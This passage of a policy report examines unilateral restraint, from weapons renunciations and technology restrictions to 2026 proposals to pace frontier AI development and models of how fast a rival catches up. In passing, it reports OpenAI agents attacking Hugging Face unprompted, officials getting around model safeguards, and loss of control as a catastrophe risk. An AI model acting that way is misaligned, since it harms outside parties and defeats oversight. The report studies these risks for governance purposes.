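| American anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Interceptors already proven | Tested in 2008 | Debris | Russia and China refused | Still in force |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 (refused) | Disputed | Large atomic bombs | Before the first test | Copying, fallout | Already at work | Not tried |
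| Multiple-warhead missiles, 1970 (refused) | High | Single-warhead missiles | Deployment about to begin | More vulnerable silos | Copied | Not tried |

In most cases where governments restrained themselves, the weapon had little value to them and a substitute was available. The hydrogen bomb shows that a substitute is not enough to guarantee restraint. Its opponents said that the United States already had one, but President Truman feared a Soviet hydrogen bomb and had the American one built anyway.

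### Cases that do not fit

Gorbachev's 1988 cuts are the hardest case to reconcile with the thesis. Tanks close to the border were central to Soviet plans for a war in Europe, no new weapon replaced them, and the chief of the General Staff objected to losing them. A defender of the thesis could answer that Gorbachev himself no longer valued the tanks because he did not intend to fight that kind of war. But if value can be judged by the army's view in one case and the leader's in another, depending on which fits the thesis, no case could refute it.

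The American test halt of 1992 is also a difficult case for the thesis that states give up only weapons they do not value, since Congress imposed it on a president who wanted to continue testing. The thesis fits this case better if "value" means marginal military value, or what a weapon or test adds to what a state already has. By 1992 another test would have added little to what American designers knew. The Soviet tank withdrawals fit this version only partly, since the Soviet Union had plenty of tanks but withdrew some of those best placed for a quick attack.

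Khrushchev's troop cuts show that a leader can also give up forces because he expects them to become less valuable. He expected missiles to replace the troops, but in the Berlin crisis of 1961 he wanted the troops after all.

The evidence supports a weaker rule than Williams's. States are much more likely to give up a weapon that adds little to their security, but a determined leader or parliament sometimes gives up one that the armed forces want. Such exceptions are few, and even in these cases the states kept large forces of other kinds.

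### When development levels off

In a UNIDIR study, Bidgood and Revill compare Nixon's renunciation, Gorbachev's 1985 test halt and the 1991 withdrawals. They suggest that unilateral steps are more viable once the development or production of a weapon has levelled off, as it had on both sides in 1991 but only on the Soviet side in 1985.

Bidgood and Revill also find that states tend to act alone when a problem is urgent or when mistrust rules out joint action, and that pressure at home affects both the decision to act and the response. Rivals find it hard to believe that a step is sincere, so its timing, the way a leader announces it and the leader's reputation all matter. Even a successful step may take years to bring results. They also find that a fair amount of trust must already exist for a rival to read the signal correctly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use restraint to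 create trust.

They present these findings only as hypotheses. They studied just three cases, all steps that a government actually took, so their study, like a list of renunciations, leaves out restraint that governments rejected. The two refusals fit their main finding. In 1950 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, and in 1970 the United States was about to deploy MIRVs while the Soviet Union had not yet tested any.

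It is hard to tell whether states give up weapons because development has levelled off or because the weapons have little value to them, since a state that has finished a programme has usually got most of what it wanted from it. American submarine missiles help to separate the two explanations. Their modernisation was well advanced by 1991, but the United States valued them more than its other nuclear forces, and Bush would reduce their warheads only in return for Russian concessions. A pause in development seems to make restraint possible mainly for weapons that a state can do without.

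Bidgood and Revill think now is a poor time for unilateral nuclear steps because the nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals and some are expanding them. They expect a better opportunity when money and political support for those programmes level off, and think there may already be an opportunity for unilateral steps on space and biological weapons.

### Landmines and the return of value

A weapon that a state gives up because it has little use can become useful again. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them and go on killing civilians long after a war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all joined. Russia, which borders all five and was the neighbour they most feared, never joined, so their restraint towards it was one-sided. Finland hesitated for years because mines were part of its plan for defending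 a long land border. It joined in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led five of Russia's neighbours to reconsider giving up anti-personnel mines. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023, which showed how well mines could still slow an army. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans the mines, and Finland's government announced the same intention in April. All five parliaments had approved withdrawal by the end of June. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

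Mines had changed little since these countries gave them up, but they became more valuable as the threat grew. This supports Williams's view that a weapon's value determines whether states give it up. It also means that a weapon's low value when a state gives it up cannot guarantee that the restraint will last. The threat was not the only factor. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty, which it had helped to create. Its border is much shorter than Finland's, so it had less to lose by staying.

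## National limits on civilian technology and the work that moves abroad

When a government restricts a civilian technology, some of the work may continue in another country, an effect known as displacement. Civilian scientists and companies can sometimes move abroad to carry on their work, whereas engineers can seldom do so after their state gives up a weapon. A government that restricts a technology because it is dangerous could therefore lose the industry and still face much of the danger.

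### The leakage rate

Climate economists measure displacement with the leakage rate. This is the rise in activity abroad that a restriction causes, divided by the fall it causes at home. Suppose a country taxes its steelworks and their emissions fall by 100 tonnes, but foreign steelworks win some of the orders and emit 20 tonnes more. The leakage rate is 20 per cent, and world emissions still fall by 80 tonnes. In general:

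net reduction = fall at home × (1 − leakage rate)

A restriction therefore reduces the total as long as the leakage rate is below 100 per cent, the point at which it only moves the activity. The economist Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared 12 economic models in 2012 and found that estimated leakage from carbon limits in rich countries ranged from 5 to 19 per cent.

It is hard to measure how much work a restriction moves abroad. Suppose a country bans a kind of experiment, and its laboratories run 600 fewer projects as a result. Over the next two years, the number of projects abroad rises from 500 to 900, but it would have reached 750 without the ban because foreign laboratories were already expanding. The ban therefore caused only 150 of the new projects, which is a leakage rate of 25 per cent, and the world has 450 fewer projects. Attributing the whole rise of 400 to the ban would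 put the rate at 67 per cent. Researchers cannot observe the figure of 750, so they have to estimate it from similar fields or countries that had no ban.

The leakage rate also doesn't account for differences in danger between projects. If work moves to laboratories with weaker safety rules, the total danger can rise even though total work falls. For danger to rise at a leakage rate of 25 per cent, each displaced project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as the ones that stopped. At 67 per cent, one and a half times would be enough.

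### Supersonic airliners

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner, just over six months after Britain and France had signed a treaty to build Concorde. The federal government paid for most of the development of Boeing's design. In March 1971 both houses of Congress voted to stop the project, after protests about the expense, the noise of sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Supporters warned that the United States was handing leadership in aviation to its rivals.

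Little if any of the work moved abroad. Boeing laid off thousands of people, but Concorde already had its own designers and factories and had been flying since 1969. A new British government wanted to withdraw from Concorde in 1964 but stayed, partly because the treaty with France had no exit clause. Britain and France would probably have spent about as much on Concorde whatever Congress did.

Britain and France also gained little from having the Western market to themselves. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973, and only British Airways and Air France bought the aircraft. The two governments spent more than £1 billion on development, several times the original estimate, and recovered very little of it. The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner carried passengers for only seven months. Congress avoided a similar loss partly by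 luck, because it voted before the 1973 oil crisis made an aircraft that burned so much fuel much harder to sell.

### Reprocessing nuclear fuel

Reprocessing plants dissolve used reactor fuel in acid and separate out the plutonium, which can be used in reactors or bombs. In 1974 India used plutonium from a reprocessing plant in its first nuclear explosion. On 28 October 1976 President Gerald Ford said the United States should not go ahead with commercial reprocessing unless the world could control the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. In April 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. Both presidents hoped other countries would do the same.

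The countries with the largest programmes did not give up reprocessing nuclear fuel. France expanded its plant at La Hague. Britain approved a large new one at Windscale in 1978, after a public inquiry. Japan, which had little fuel of its own and wanted to use its uranium more fully, started up a plant at Tokai in 1977 and began building a much larger one at Rokkasho in 1993. France announced in December 1976 that it would stop exporting reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in 1977, but American diplomats had been pressing both governments, so these decisions are weak evidence that one country's example persuades others.

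The American decision against commercial reprocessing mostly failed as an example to other countries, but it moved almost no work abroad. American power companies stored their used fuel instead of sending it to France or Britain, and now hold about 90,000 tonnes. The French and British plants earned much of their foreign income from Japan and West Germany, whose governments had their own reasons to reprocess. The United States also had little reprocessing work to lose, since in 1976 it had no commercial plant in operation and one unfinished plant in South Carolina.

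President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company took up reprocessing. The reason was probably cost, since reprocessing was still expensive after uranium had become cheap. Supporters of the technology instead blame the fear that a later president would stop it again. Britain closed its newer plant in 2018 and was left with about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium, which it has decided to dispose of. Rokkasho was due to open in 1997, and by 2024 its owner had postponed completion 27 times.

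### Embryonic stem cells

Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells in the laboratory in 1998. The cells can develop into any tissue in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for this research to cell lines that already existed. His policy did not restrict work that companies, charities or individual states paid for.

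Some scientists left the United States, including Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in California who moved to the University of Cambridge in 2001. But a country's share of published papers can fall even as its output grows. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick found in 2006 that American groups had published 10 of the 30 papers on human embryonic stem cells in 2002, and 20 of the 77 in 2004. American output doubled while the American share fell from a third to about a quarter.

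In 2012, Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern tried to estimate what would have happened without the policy. They compared American and foreign papers that built on the founding discoveries, and used RNA interference, another new field, to check how American science was doing generally. American output was 35 to 40 per cent below the level they expected without the policy, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from scientists at elite universities, who could more easily find other money, and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

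This is good evidence that the policy set American research back for a time, but it does not give a leakage rate. The method measures the gap between the United States and other countries, and each paper that moves abroad widens that gap twice, by lowering the American count and raising the foreign one. Suppose each side would have published 100 papers without the policy. If the United States published 62 and the others still published 100, the gap would be 38 per cent and leakage would be zero. If 23 American papers moved abroad instead, the totals would be 77 and 123. The gap would be almost the same, but leakage would be 100 per cent.

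The pattern of recovery suggests that much of the work continued in the country with new funding or partners. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, so some of the work that federal policy discouraged probably moved between states.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted their export, because the National Security Agency feared losing the ability to read foreign communications. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) describes how banks, hospitals and online shops came to need strong encryption while these controls were in force. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, one of which a graduate student broke in three and a half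 hours in 1997.

Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries in 1999, 149 more than a survey had found 18 months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. The internet was growing so fast that many of these products would have appeared anyway, but some work clearly moved because of the controls. In 1999 RSA, a leading American encryption company, opened a subsidiary in Australia so that it could sell strong products worldwide. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, exploited a gap in the rules by printing its source code in books. They shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

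The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, not to stop Americans from making it. Leakage is therefore best measured as the share of American companies' lost sales that went to foreign suppliers of equally strong products. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely did limit the spread of strong encryption, so leakage was probably below 100 per cent overall. But the users who most worried the security agencies could still get it, and for them leakage was probably close to 100 per cent.

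The controls also slowed the use of strong encryption inside the United States, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost market share because of them. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and the government removed most of the controls within a few years. But engineers had built the weak export versions into common standards, and in 2015 security researchers found that attackers could still make some websites use them.

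### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The closest AI case is Italy's block on ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, from 31 March to 28 April 2023. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data and lifted the block after the company responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They subtracted the change in output in Austria and France from the change in Italy to cancel out anything that affected all three countries equally. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half during the first two working days, then recovered. Releases are rare, occurring on about 2 per cent of user-days, and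 broader measures of output did not change significantly.

The two economists have replaced the paper that gave the 50 per cent figure, though people still quote it. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the block and the four after. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues, the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Less experienced programmers were slightly more active without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer lost time to its mistakes.

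Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks and reached a different result. Italian output fell by 6.4 per cent during the block and returned to normal afterwards, and novices lost the most. They argue that a window of a few days is too short to show the effect. But their own estimate for the first week alone is a larger fall, of 8.7 per cent, so the short window cannot fully explain the difference. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. Together, the studies suggest that the block had a small effect at most, and it remains unclear whether it helped or hurt beginners.

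Many Italians also looked for ways around the block, such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale where 100 is the highest level of interest in the period. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, was about 9 per cent higher over the week. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, lists this evasion among the limits of the earlier team's study, along with the block's short duration and the likelihood that some of the programmers had never used ChatGPT. GitHub's own AI coding assistant, Copilot, also remained available.

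Strictly speaking, none of this was displacement, because Italians who used a VPN kept programming in Italy. Their evasion reduced the fall in output at home but did not raise output abroad. The block also restricted the use of one product, not AI development. It is useful evidence of how well a country can keep its people from using a foreign service, but very little evidence of where AI developers would go if their own government restricted them.

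### Longer and later restrictions on AI

People have also got around longer restrictions on use. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and China also restricts it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a program to recognise words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", in the abstracts of scientific papers. By August 2023 they detected its use in about 12.6 per cent of new papers, and use was higher in the countries without legal access. Scientists who do not write in English every day have more reason to want such help, so the team also compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. The countries differ in other ways, so this does not show that a ban increases use, but the restrictions did not stop scientists from using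 ChatGPT.

In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two American AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reports that officials had apparently found ways around the models' safeguards. The 12 June order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to be sure of complying, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. DW reported that the government lifted the restriction about three weeks later.

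Foreign competitors quickly presented themselves as more reliable. Shares in the Chinese AI company Z.ai rose by more than 30 per cent in a day after it released a new model that anyone could download, Fortune (2026) reported. But on OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to many companies' models, demand for Chinese models had overtaken demand for American ones before the three-week interruption, so the interruption can explain very little of the shift. In August Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had about 12 per cent of the platform's traffic but roughly half of the spending, so customers were evidently still willing to pay more for its models.

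China has also restricted AI products. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a July 2026 rule that made large Chinese companies withdraw their AI companion apps. No one seems to have carefully measured yet how many users or developers went elsewhere after either the American or the Chinese restriction.

### What decides whether work moves

Work moves abroad most easily when it needs few people and little equipment. A few programmers could rebuild PGP in Europe from a printed book, but a half-built reprocessing plant in South Carolina had to stay where it was. Vermeer similarly distinguishes physical things, which governments can monitor and control, from knowledge or code, which they mostly cannot.

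For work to move abroad, its funding has to move too. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, finds that countries have more easily stopped projects alone when a single institution controlled the work and it would not be profitable for years. The supersonic airliner fits this description. Boeing depended on the government to pay for development, so when Congress stopped funding it, no private investor took the design abroad. American stem cell scientists had other sources of money, and many used them to continue at home.

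Foreign capacity matters in two ways that are easy to confuse. If other countries already have the skills and are looking for customers or staff, they can take on work that a restriction drives out, as foreign encryption companies did. If they have already committed to their own programmes, as Britain and France had with Concorde, they may carry on at the same pace, so rivals go ahead but the restriction displaces no work. The restricting country can then judge the restriction by its own gains and losses alone, as Sweden could when it considered building nuclear weapons.

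A large home market discourages companies from leaving, because they must usually obey a country's rules to sell there. OpenAI, for example, addressed the Italian regulator's concerns instead of abandoning Italy. A large market's rules can also affect work abroad. The United States banned civil supersonic flights over its land in 1973, which removed many of the routes on which airlines might have wanted to fly Concorde. Market size does less to keep work from moving abroad when a rule covers only development, since a company could then do the work in one country and sell the results in another.

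The effect of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. Few companies would move their staff abroad to escape a restriction they expect to end within weeks, so the Italian and American interruptions probably understate what a lasting one would do. But the effect can also fade with time, as it did in stem cell research as American scientists found other funding over two or three years.

A country can reduce displacement further if it controls something that foreign producers need. The United States had supplied much of the enriched uranium in other countries' reactors and had kept the right to approve or refuse its reprocessing. Japan therefore needed American permission to start its Tokai reprocessing plant in 1977, and Carter gave it only after months of negotiation and with limits on how much fuel the plant could handle. Advanced AI chips give the United States similar leverage over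 foreign AI developers.

Using such a hold gives other countries a reason to escape it. Three days after the American order of June 2026, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for greater European digital autonomy. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) reported that the order had confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch" and increased interest in home-grown AI. If Europe builds more of its own AI, a later American restriction will have less effect there.

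## What one country would lose by slowing frontier AI alone

The American order of June 2026 restricted who could use two AI models but did not restrict work on their successors. Several proposals made since then would slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Supporters call this pacing, which means deliberately keeping development below its maximum speed.

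### The proposals of 2026

The AI employees' letter of July called for international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quoted the letter in *How to pace the US frontier* and suggested that the United States could start with rules at home.

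In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his own three-step proposal. He worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had also attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

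In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law to put this into practice. Its most specific provision is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help develop later ones. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

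House Speaker Johnson warned that the United States could lose its edge over China under a moratorium, but Amodei did not ask for one. The White House has backed the less demanding parts of the plan. Amodei credits the administration with agreeing with China on an incident hotline and recommending steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. Chinese leaders have spoken out against "new historical injustices" in AI, according to *America First*, an online essay written soon after the July letter. They would probably resist any limits that preserved the American lead.

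No government has yet slowed frontier AI development. In August, Lifland and colleagues thought the American government could require a slowdown with almost no preparation. In mid-November, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still expected an attempt only "at some point in the near future" and complained that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, also finds the term vague. It recommends preparing the option now without deciding whether to use it. Anthropic has delayed one of its own training runs, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But a company that slows alone can fall behind competitors at home as well as abroad.

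### Slowing alone, together or first

Johnson's warning applies to a country that slows while its rival does not. It applies much less to two countries slowing together, the kind of slowdown the July letter meant. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, likewise urged American and Chinese officials to use their September talks to discuss moderating the speed of development in both countries.

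A country could also slow down first and keep to the slower pace only if others follow. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This resembles Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear testing.

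### How far ahead the United States is

Recent estimates of the American lead over China in model capability range from two to nine months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts the leading American companies six to nine months ahead. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap has narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three. These estimates depend heavily on which models and tests analysts compare.

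The American lead in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) is larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the United States' share of the world's total at 77 per cent in May 2025 and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. That ratio is about three to one, but CSIS thought the gap in computing power was wider. In the autumn of 2026, Freedom Frequency put the ratio at about seven to one and Forethought, a research organisation, at nine to one. These figures do not establish a trend, because the analysts did not all count the same thing.

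It is much harder to say how far China's progress depends on American work. Companies that are behind can acquire a leader's methods or results, a process called diffusion, by reading published research, stealing secrets, or training their models on a better model's answers, which engineers call distillation. Nobody has published a reliable measure of how much Chinese companies gain from diffusion.

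In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States simply slowed down. He proposed widening the lead with export controls on chips and using part of it for safety. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead. By the estimates above, six months would now use up most of the lead or exceed it.

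### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A leader that stops may have more time than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of restraint between two rivals, divides the follower's progress into two parts:

follower's monthly progress = own research + d × gap

Here d is the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the gap is 100 points, and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research and 13.2 per cent of the gap from diffusion. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, so it is six months behind at that speed. But if the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. After six months, 31 points remain and the follower is gaining only about 7.5 a month. It catches up after 12 months.

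In general, if a is the follower's own research and G is the gap when the leader halts:

months to catch up = ln(1 + dG/a) ÷ d

This simple version keeps the pace of the follower's own research constant. In Gan's full version, that research speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and the follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion.

Gan assumed both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, taking them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and worked out how much diffusion would make them consistent. The result is sensitive to the lag. In the simple version, a four-month lag would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 per cent.

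The compute estimates suggest that China would catch up in less than 12 months. Gan's follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would support, but China has about a ninth of American compute even on Forethought's estimate. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a ninth of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do its own research at a third of the leader's speed. Gan calculates that a follower still six months behind would catch up in 9.1 months if its own research ran at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and in 7.6 months at 42 per cent, so China's time would fall between the two.

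### How slowing can raise the total risk

A country that slows makes its own AI safer, but its rival may still build dangerous AI. In Gan's scenario, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI, before either builds a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. Most of that risk comes from the leader.

Gan tested a rule under which researchers may use only models that are at least a certain number of months old, much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 68 per cent when there is no follower, but raises the total risk from 80 to 87 per cent when a follower is racing. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk raises the total even more, to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to bring its own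 dangerous models up to the same level.

Other ways of slowing reduce the total risk. If the leader halts for 12 months at the start and uses the time for safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent. A joint halt of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27 per cent, but two countries can halt together for longer without either being overtaken. A joint halt of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

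These results also assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the final level, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop others. If the danger from the follower continues, the risk is 94 per cent with the leader's 12-month halt and 79 per cent with the joint 24-month halt. Gan also chose or borrowed the catastrophe rate, the growth of compute and the follower's slower safety research. The percentages are useful for comparing rules, but they are not forecasts.

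### The argument from compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) accepts the safety case for slowing and asks whether the United States could slow down and remain secure. Parrack thinks it could, because its real advantage is compute rather than a few months' lead in research. Parrack proposes that the United States slow research but keep putting AI to use.

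Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so the American company's research is only about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States then has 8.5 units left to run AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run far more copies.

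Parrack adds that a race may be slower than it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, so a steadier pace might lose little time. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. This is plausible, but a government that wants fewer setbacks could require better safeguards without limiting research.

China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies compete, which would remove much of the 3.5-fold advantage that each leading American company now has. But by Parrack's ratio, any company with a ninth of American compute would still have as much as all of China.

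A failure of chip controls would weaken the argument more. If the national compute ratio fell from nine to three, and the ratio between companies fell with it, a leading American company would have only about 1.2 times its rival's compute. Its research would be about 8 per cent faster than its rival's, leaving almost no lead to give up for safety.

Parrack also considers the possibility that China pulls ahead by accident. The advantage in numbers is reassuring if the two countries' models are about equal, but less so if China's are clearly better, because many copies of a weaker model may not make up for a capability it lacks.

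### Whether rivals would slow down too

If China learns much from American models, slowing their development should slow China as well. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Under the inequality set out earlier, restraint brings a gain only if the rival chooses to hold back, but here the rival would slow down whether it wanted to or not. A state that gave up a weapon could not expect to slow a rival that already knew how to build one.

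*America First* takes the argument furthest and suggests, as speculation, that American action alone might be nearly as effective as a treaty. It accepts that Chinese progress would continue, since Chinese engineers have invented techniques that American companies now use. It proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models that are already public.

Researchers could estimate that share by training similar models with and without answers from American ones. They could also check whether Chinese progress speeds up after a major American release and slows as the gap closes, as Gan's equation predicts. The three-week withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was probably too short to reveal much.

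An American company could also delay its releases while still improving its models in private. Chinese companies would then have less to copy, and the United States would keep its lead. But this would not address Amodei's main fear, that companies will use their best models internally to build better ones.

### The case against slowing alone

Thiessen (2026) argues in *The AI danger that matters most?* that losing the lead in AI would be far more dangerous than losing it in nuclear missiles. The United States could have caught up in missiles by building them faster. But better AI helps to build better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up. Thiessen quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, as saying that the leader could keep improving in a way the follower is "incapable of ever matching".

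This is a serious argument, because progress in AI research very likely compounds. In Gan's scenario, the same compute produces research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the beginning, so a month's lead is worth more later. But compounding also favours the country with more compute. CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, expected America's compute advantage to reinforce itself and widen its lead. Gan finds that a leader could halt for 36 months, be overtaken, and still reach the final level first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. That result depends on the follower in Gan's scenario being very weak. Against a rival with a ninth of its compute or more, a leader would be unwise to count on recovering.

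Gan assumes that diffusion closes part of the gap each month, but a spy who copied a finished model could close nearly all of it at once. Parrack warns that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile government. Theft is also a danger if the United States races, since a faster programme produces more valuable models to steal, but a leader that had slowed would find it harder to rebuild its lead.

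The United States relies on chip controls to keep its lead in compute, and Chinese buyers have repeatedly used front companies to evade them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten the controls. Gan's calculations suggest that limiting diffusion would also gain time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as chip controls might, extends the 12-month catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion, through better security or limits on distillation, extends it to 14.9 months.

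The controls could also give the United States something to bargain with. Anthropic thinks democracies would have their best chance of engaging China on safety after defending their compute advantage and disrupting distillation. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, so it would gain commercially from both measures. Lifland would put restraint before negotiation, the order that Cooper rejects for nuclear weapons.

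Some analysts doubt that controls can keep the United States ahead. The Asia Society analysis argues that the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed despite them. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying technology to China preserves the American lead, and it also rejects the claim that domestic rules would cede AI leadership to China. But if controls achieve little, the United States would have less room to slow down for safety without losing its lead, so the two positions are not easy to reconcile.

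### How much delay the lead would cover

The United States' loss would depend on how much it slowed. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from Lifland's group and found a delay of about four months for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The delays are modest because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even if China did not slow at all, a US lead of six to nine months would be enough to absorb these delays, but a lead of two or three months would not be enough for the longer ones.

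Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter limit. From January 2027, companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable, which Larsen and Dean estimate would gain about a year. That is longer than any of the estimates of the American lead, but a leader that slows is harder to overtake than one that halts. In Gan's model, the leader stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower could through the follower's own research alone. This roughly requires the leader to use as much compute for research as the follower does.

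If a Chinese company spent half its compute on research, an American company with 3.5 times as much compute would need to spend about 14 per cent of its own to match it. The 15 per cent cap would only just allow that. The American company might stay ahead, but its lead would shrink until it had almost no time to react if something went wrong. If China pooled its compute or bought more chips, the cap would be too low. A rule that limited only domestic research could also push some of it abroad.

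Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Larsen and Dean think one year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want to use that year to set up a more lasting arrangement. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

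## Where the historical cases resemble AI and where they do not

Predictions about what would follow if a government slowed frontier AI rest partly on comparisons with older technologies, usually nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many of these works stress that AI is mostly software, that it improves faster than nuclear weapons did, that private companies build it, and that governments do not agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear dangers after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful because it is informative to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Cases of unilateral restraint are useful in the same way, though a different case best matches each feature of AI.

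### What a state would give up

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), which studies attempts at control since ancient times, finds that a weapon's military value most influences whether states will limit it. States weigh that value against how horrible or destabilising the weapon seems. In military value, frontier AI comes closest to the hydrogen bomb, which Truman ordered because the Soviet Union could build one too. Armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, logistics and autonomous weapons, so the resemblance suggests that states are less likely to show restraint.

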